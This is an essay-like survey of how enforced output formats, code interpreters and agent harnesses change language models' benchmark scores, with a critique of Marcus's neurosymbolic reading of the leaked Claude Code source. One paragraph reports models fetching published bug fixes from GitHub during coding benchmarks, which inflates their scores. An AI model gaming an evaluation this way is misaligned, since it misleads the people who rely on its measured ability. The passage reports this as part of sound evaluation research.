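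Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested how often a model with 1.5 billion parameters produced valid and correct calendar entries from 200 meeting requests. When the prompt only asked for JSON, every entry was valid and 91.5% were correct. With constrained decoding, every entry was still valid, but only 48% were correct. Almost all the errors were wrong durations. For example, the model gave a 30-minute meeting with Leo a duration of 180 minutes, in a well-formed entry that a calendar program would accept.

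### How much accuracy a format costs

Asking a model for a format and enforcing it may have different effects. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two on science questions, competition mathematics and grid puzzles. The models answered without extended reasoning. These are their average scores in free text, and the change in percentage points when the prompt asked for one of four formats or a program also enforced it:

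| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |

The enforced figures for Claude and Grok cover only JSON. GPT-5.4-nano also did well with enforced JSON, and its large drop came from the other three formats. For the open models, requesting a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by 1.6.

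*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three models and attributes most of the accuracy loss from JSON output to enforcing the format. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, about 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The size and even the source of the loss depend on the model, so developers have to measure it for the one they use.

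The difficulty of the problem matters too. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that JSON made little difference on school arithmetic but a large one on hard competition problems. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to reason inside a JSON form with several fields, but only to 80.7% when the prompt asked for the same information in ordinary prose. Much of the loss in JSON came from answers that ran out of tokens. Lee and colleagues saw no loss with the same model, so the particular form and the token limit probably matter a lot. Even Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, solved seven fewer of 133 competition problems in JSON, lowering its score from 96.2% to 91.0%.

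The worst result came from forcing GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call. It scored 10%, compared with 60% in free text, because its replies contained only the function's inputs and no reasoning steps. The remedy in several of these studies is to let the model reason freely and apply the format only to the answer. In Fan's test, this raised Haiku's score from 54% to 82%, compared with 89% without JSON.

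Constraints can also improve answers if they carry information about the task. Nguyen and colleagues gave small models four names and asked for the last letter of each. The models reasoned freely, and a second step extracted the answer. Requiring exactly four letters in that step raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1%, with the same reasoning in both cases. Constraining the reasoning itself was riskier. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally raised accuracy, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's by 6.6 points on competition problems.

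### The same model with and without code

The effect of a tool is easiest to see when the same model attempts the same problems with and without it. OpenAI published such a comparison when it announced o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a Python interpreter raised o3's score from 88.9% to 98.4% and o4-mini's from 92.7% to 99.5%. Both models already scored high without the interpreter, which limited the gain in points, but o3's error rate fell to about a seventh of what it had been. OpenAI cautioned against comparing these scores with those of models without tools, since a computer makes the exam easier. Some of the exam's problems can be solved by a short program that tries every case.

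The benefit is greater when a task involves a lot of bookkeeping, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment with rearranging lists, and close to zero when a model rarely fails, as on Wang and colleagues' short deduction problems.

Some tools let a model look up an answer instead of working it out. Many coding benchmarks consist of real bugs in public software, and the correct fix is often on GitHub. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, discarded their early runs because DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the fix in 71% of their attempts. In Dan and colleagues' tests, a leading model copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those again once GitHub was blocked. A higher score with web access may therefore come from finding published solutions rather than from better reasoning.

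### The same model in different harnesses

A harness could also improve results by, for example, choosing what the model sees or giving it better tools for editing files. Early comparisons suggested a large effect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

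Most such comparisons ran each combination once. Liu and Han point out that scores from ten runs of one unchanged system on a similar benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, differed by up to 6 points. SWE-bench Pro also had faulty tasks, and Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks.

Liu and Han therefore repeated many of their runs and blocked access to the web. They put seven models through Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Four of the models attempted a large set of about 445 tasks. These are the shares they solved in the first run:

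| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7% | 82.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5% | 69.7% | 66.6% |

Within any one harness, the best model scores about 22 to 27 points higher than the worst. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same harness did.

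There were exceptions. OpenCode did 8 to 9 points worse with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because the model's replies sometimes hit the output limit and OpenCode did not let them continue. OpenCode did 14 points better than mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. No harness was best for every model, so a result for one model may not apply to another.

Dan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with three open models on 642 repaired tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The harness had more effect on token use. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, while a second model's use was about the same in all three harnesses.

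All of these harnesses let the model run commands, so the studies don't measure how well the models would do without code execution. They suggest that the software around the interpreter adds little to current models' success on tasks like these. Improvements in the models have added much more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey, reports that mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Opus 4.5.

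### Marcus on Claude Code and o3

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) explains that a routine update included a file meant for internal debugging.

In April, Marcus argued that the leak proved Claude Code was neurosymbolic. Marcus cited a "3,167 line kernel" in a file named print.ts, describing it as largely one big IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep. In Marcus's view, Anthropic turned to classical AI methods because it found a pure language model too erratic for work that needs exact patterns. Marcus concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

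Marcus made a related argument in 2025 in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, which discusses two models that could call a Python interpreter. Belle and Marcus repeat the argument in their 2026 paper, saying that companies don't always acknowledge the interpreter's role, so people credit the language model with reasoning ability that it doesn't have on its own.

One reply concerns what the leaked code does. *The Snake That Ate Itself*, a critical essay about the leak that Marcus links to, describes the 3,167 lines as a single function in print.ts. According to a programmer it cites, the function runs the agent, limits the rate of requests, logs in to Amazon's cloud service, loads plugins, switches models and recovers from interruptions, among other things, and should have been eight to ten separate modules. *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) places the main agent loop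 in another file, query.ts, which has 1,729 lines, and the permission system is also separate.

A long list of conditions is normal for code that handles so many situations, and almost none of these jobs involve reasoning about the user's program. If such code makes a system neurosymbolic, so does the code that checks a password when someone logs in to a chatbot. The essay also describes a rule that detects frustration by searching users' messages for swear words. This is clearly symbolic pattern matching, but it doesn't help the model fix a bug.

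Liu and Han's results also weaken the claim that the symbolic code in print.ts explains Claude Code's quality. If that code were the main reason, Claude Code should clearly outperform a harness of about 100 lines, but it was 2 points ahead with Claude Opus 5.5 and slightly behind with two of the other three models. There is a stronger case that the interpreter matters, because both harnesses have one. The success of better models doesn't prove that scaling is enough, since developers also train models on programs that other programs have tested.

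Critics also object that none of this was new. OpenAI evaluated Codex, its 2021 code-writing model, by running the model's programs against tests. Program-aided language models followed in 2022. OpenAI added a code interpreter to ChatGPT in 2023, and it reported the 2025 exam scores with and without Python separately. This makes it hard to argue that the companies adopted code execution quietly, though it is fair to object when someone cites a score achieved with tools as evidence of what the model can do alone.

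The sharpest criticism is that Marcus has moved from claiming that language models are the wrong approach to claiming only that they need tools. But in a 2018 paper, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus had already argued against abandoning deep learning and for treating it "not as a universal solvent, but simply as one tool among many". Marcus later wrote on X that he did not regard the labs' use of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools as a failure.

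Marcus was already calling for a combination in the 2018 text, which partly answers the charge. But Marcus wanted something more ambitious than a model with an interpreter. In the post on Claude Code, Marcus calls neurosymbolic AI only a starting point, to be followed by work on knowledge, reasoning and models of the world, and describes the leaked symbolic code as a mess. In Antithesis' 2026 interview, *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus expects the remaining breakthroughs to take at least a decade. Claude Code therefore supports the general idea of combining neural networks with programs, but it doesn't test Marcus's more specific ideas.

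### Three definitions of neurosymbolic

Belle and Marcus leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. In the race puzzle, the model had to choose the reasoning steps itself when it wrote a Python program, whereas the solver determined the steps when the model wrote only the conditions. An interpreter runs a program as written, even if the reasoning in it is wrong.

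The line is not perfectly sharp, because a Python program can call a logic solver or contain one. It makes more sense to ask what role the symbolic part plays than which software is installed. Three definitions give different verdicts:

| System | Any program attached | Coded rules fix the reasoning steps | Symbols built into the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answering in text | No | No | No |
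| Model with enforced JSON | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Code | Yes | No, except inside programs it runs | No |
| Model that translates for a solver | Yes | Yes, after the translation | No |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | Yes, between the model's suggestions | No |
| Dhanraj and Eliasmith's arithmetic system | Yes | Yes, for eight types of calculation | Yes |

Under the first definition, nearly every commercial AI product is neurosymbolic, including one that only enforces JSON. The industry has adopted neurosymbolic AI in that sense, but we can infer little about reasoning from this, because enforced JSON qualifies even when it makes a model's answers worse.

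The second definition is closer to what Belle and Marcus argue for elsewhere in the paper. They point to skills such as substituting one symbol for another, or inferring that a is above c when a is above b and b is above c, and conclude that a logical solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable". In Claude Code, the model decides which files to read, what might be wrong and what to try next, so its success is not evidence that a separate solver is needed. It is better evidence that a model can direct its own work when a computer reports exactly what happened at each step.

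The third definition covers networks with rules or symbols in their design, and some of the research that Belle and Marcus survey comes close to it. In one family of systems, a network estimates facts and a logic program works out what follows from them. Suppose a network reads one handwritten digit as a 3 with 90% probability and as an 8 with 10%, and reads another as a 5 with certainty. The program then gives the sum as 8 with 90% probability and 13 with 10%. The network can learn from the correct sum alone, because the rule for addition connects the sum to the digits. No part of a coding harness combines a network with rules in this way.
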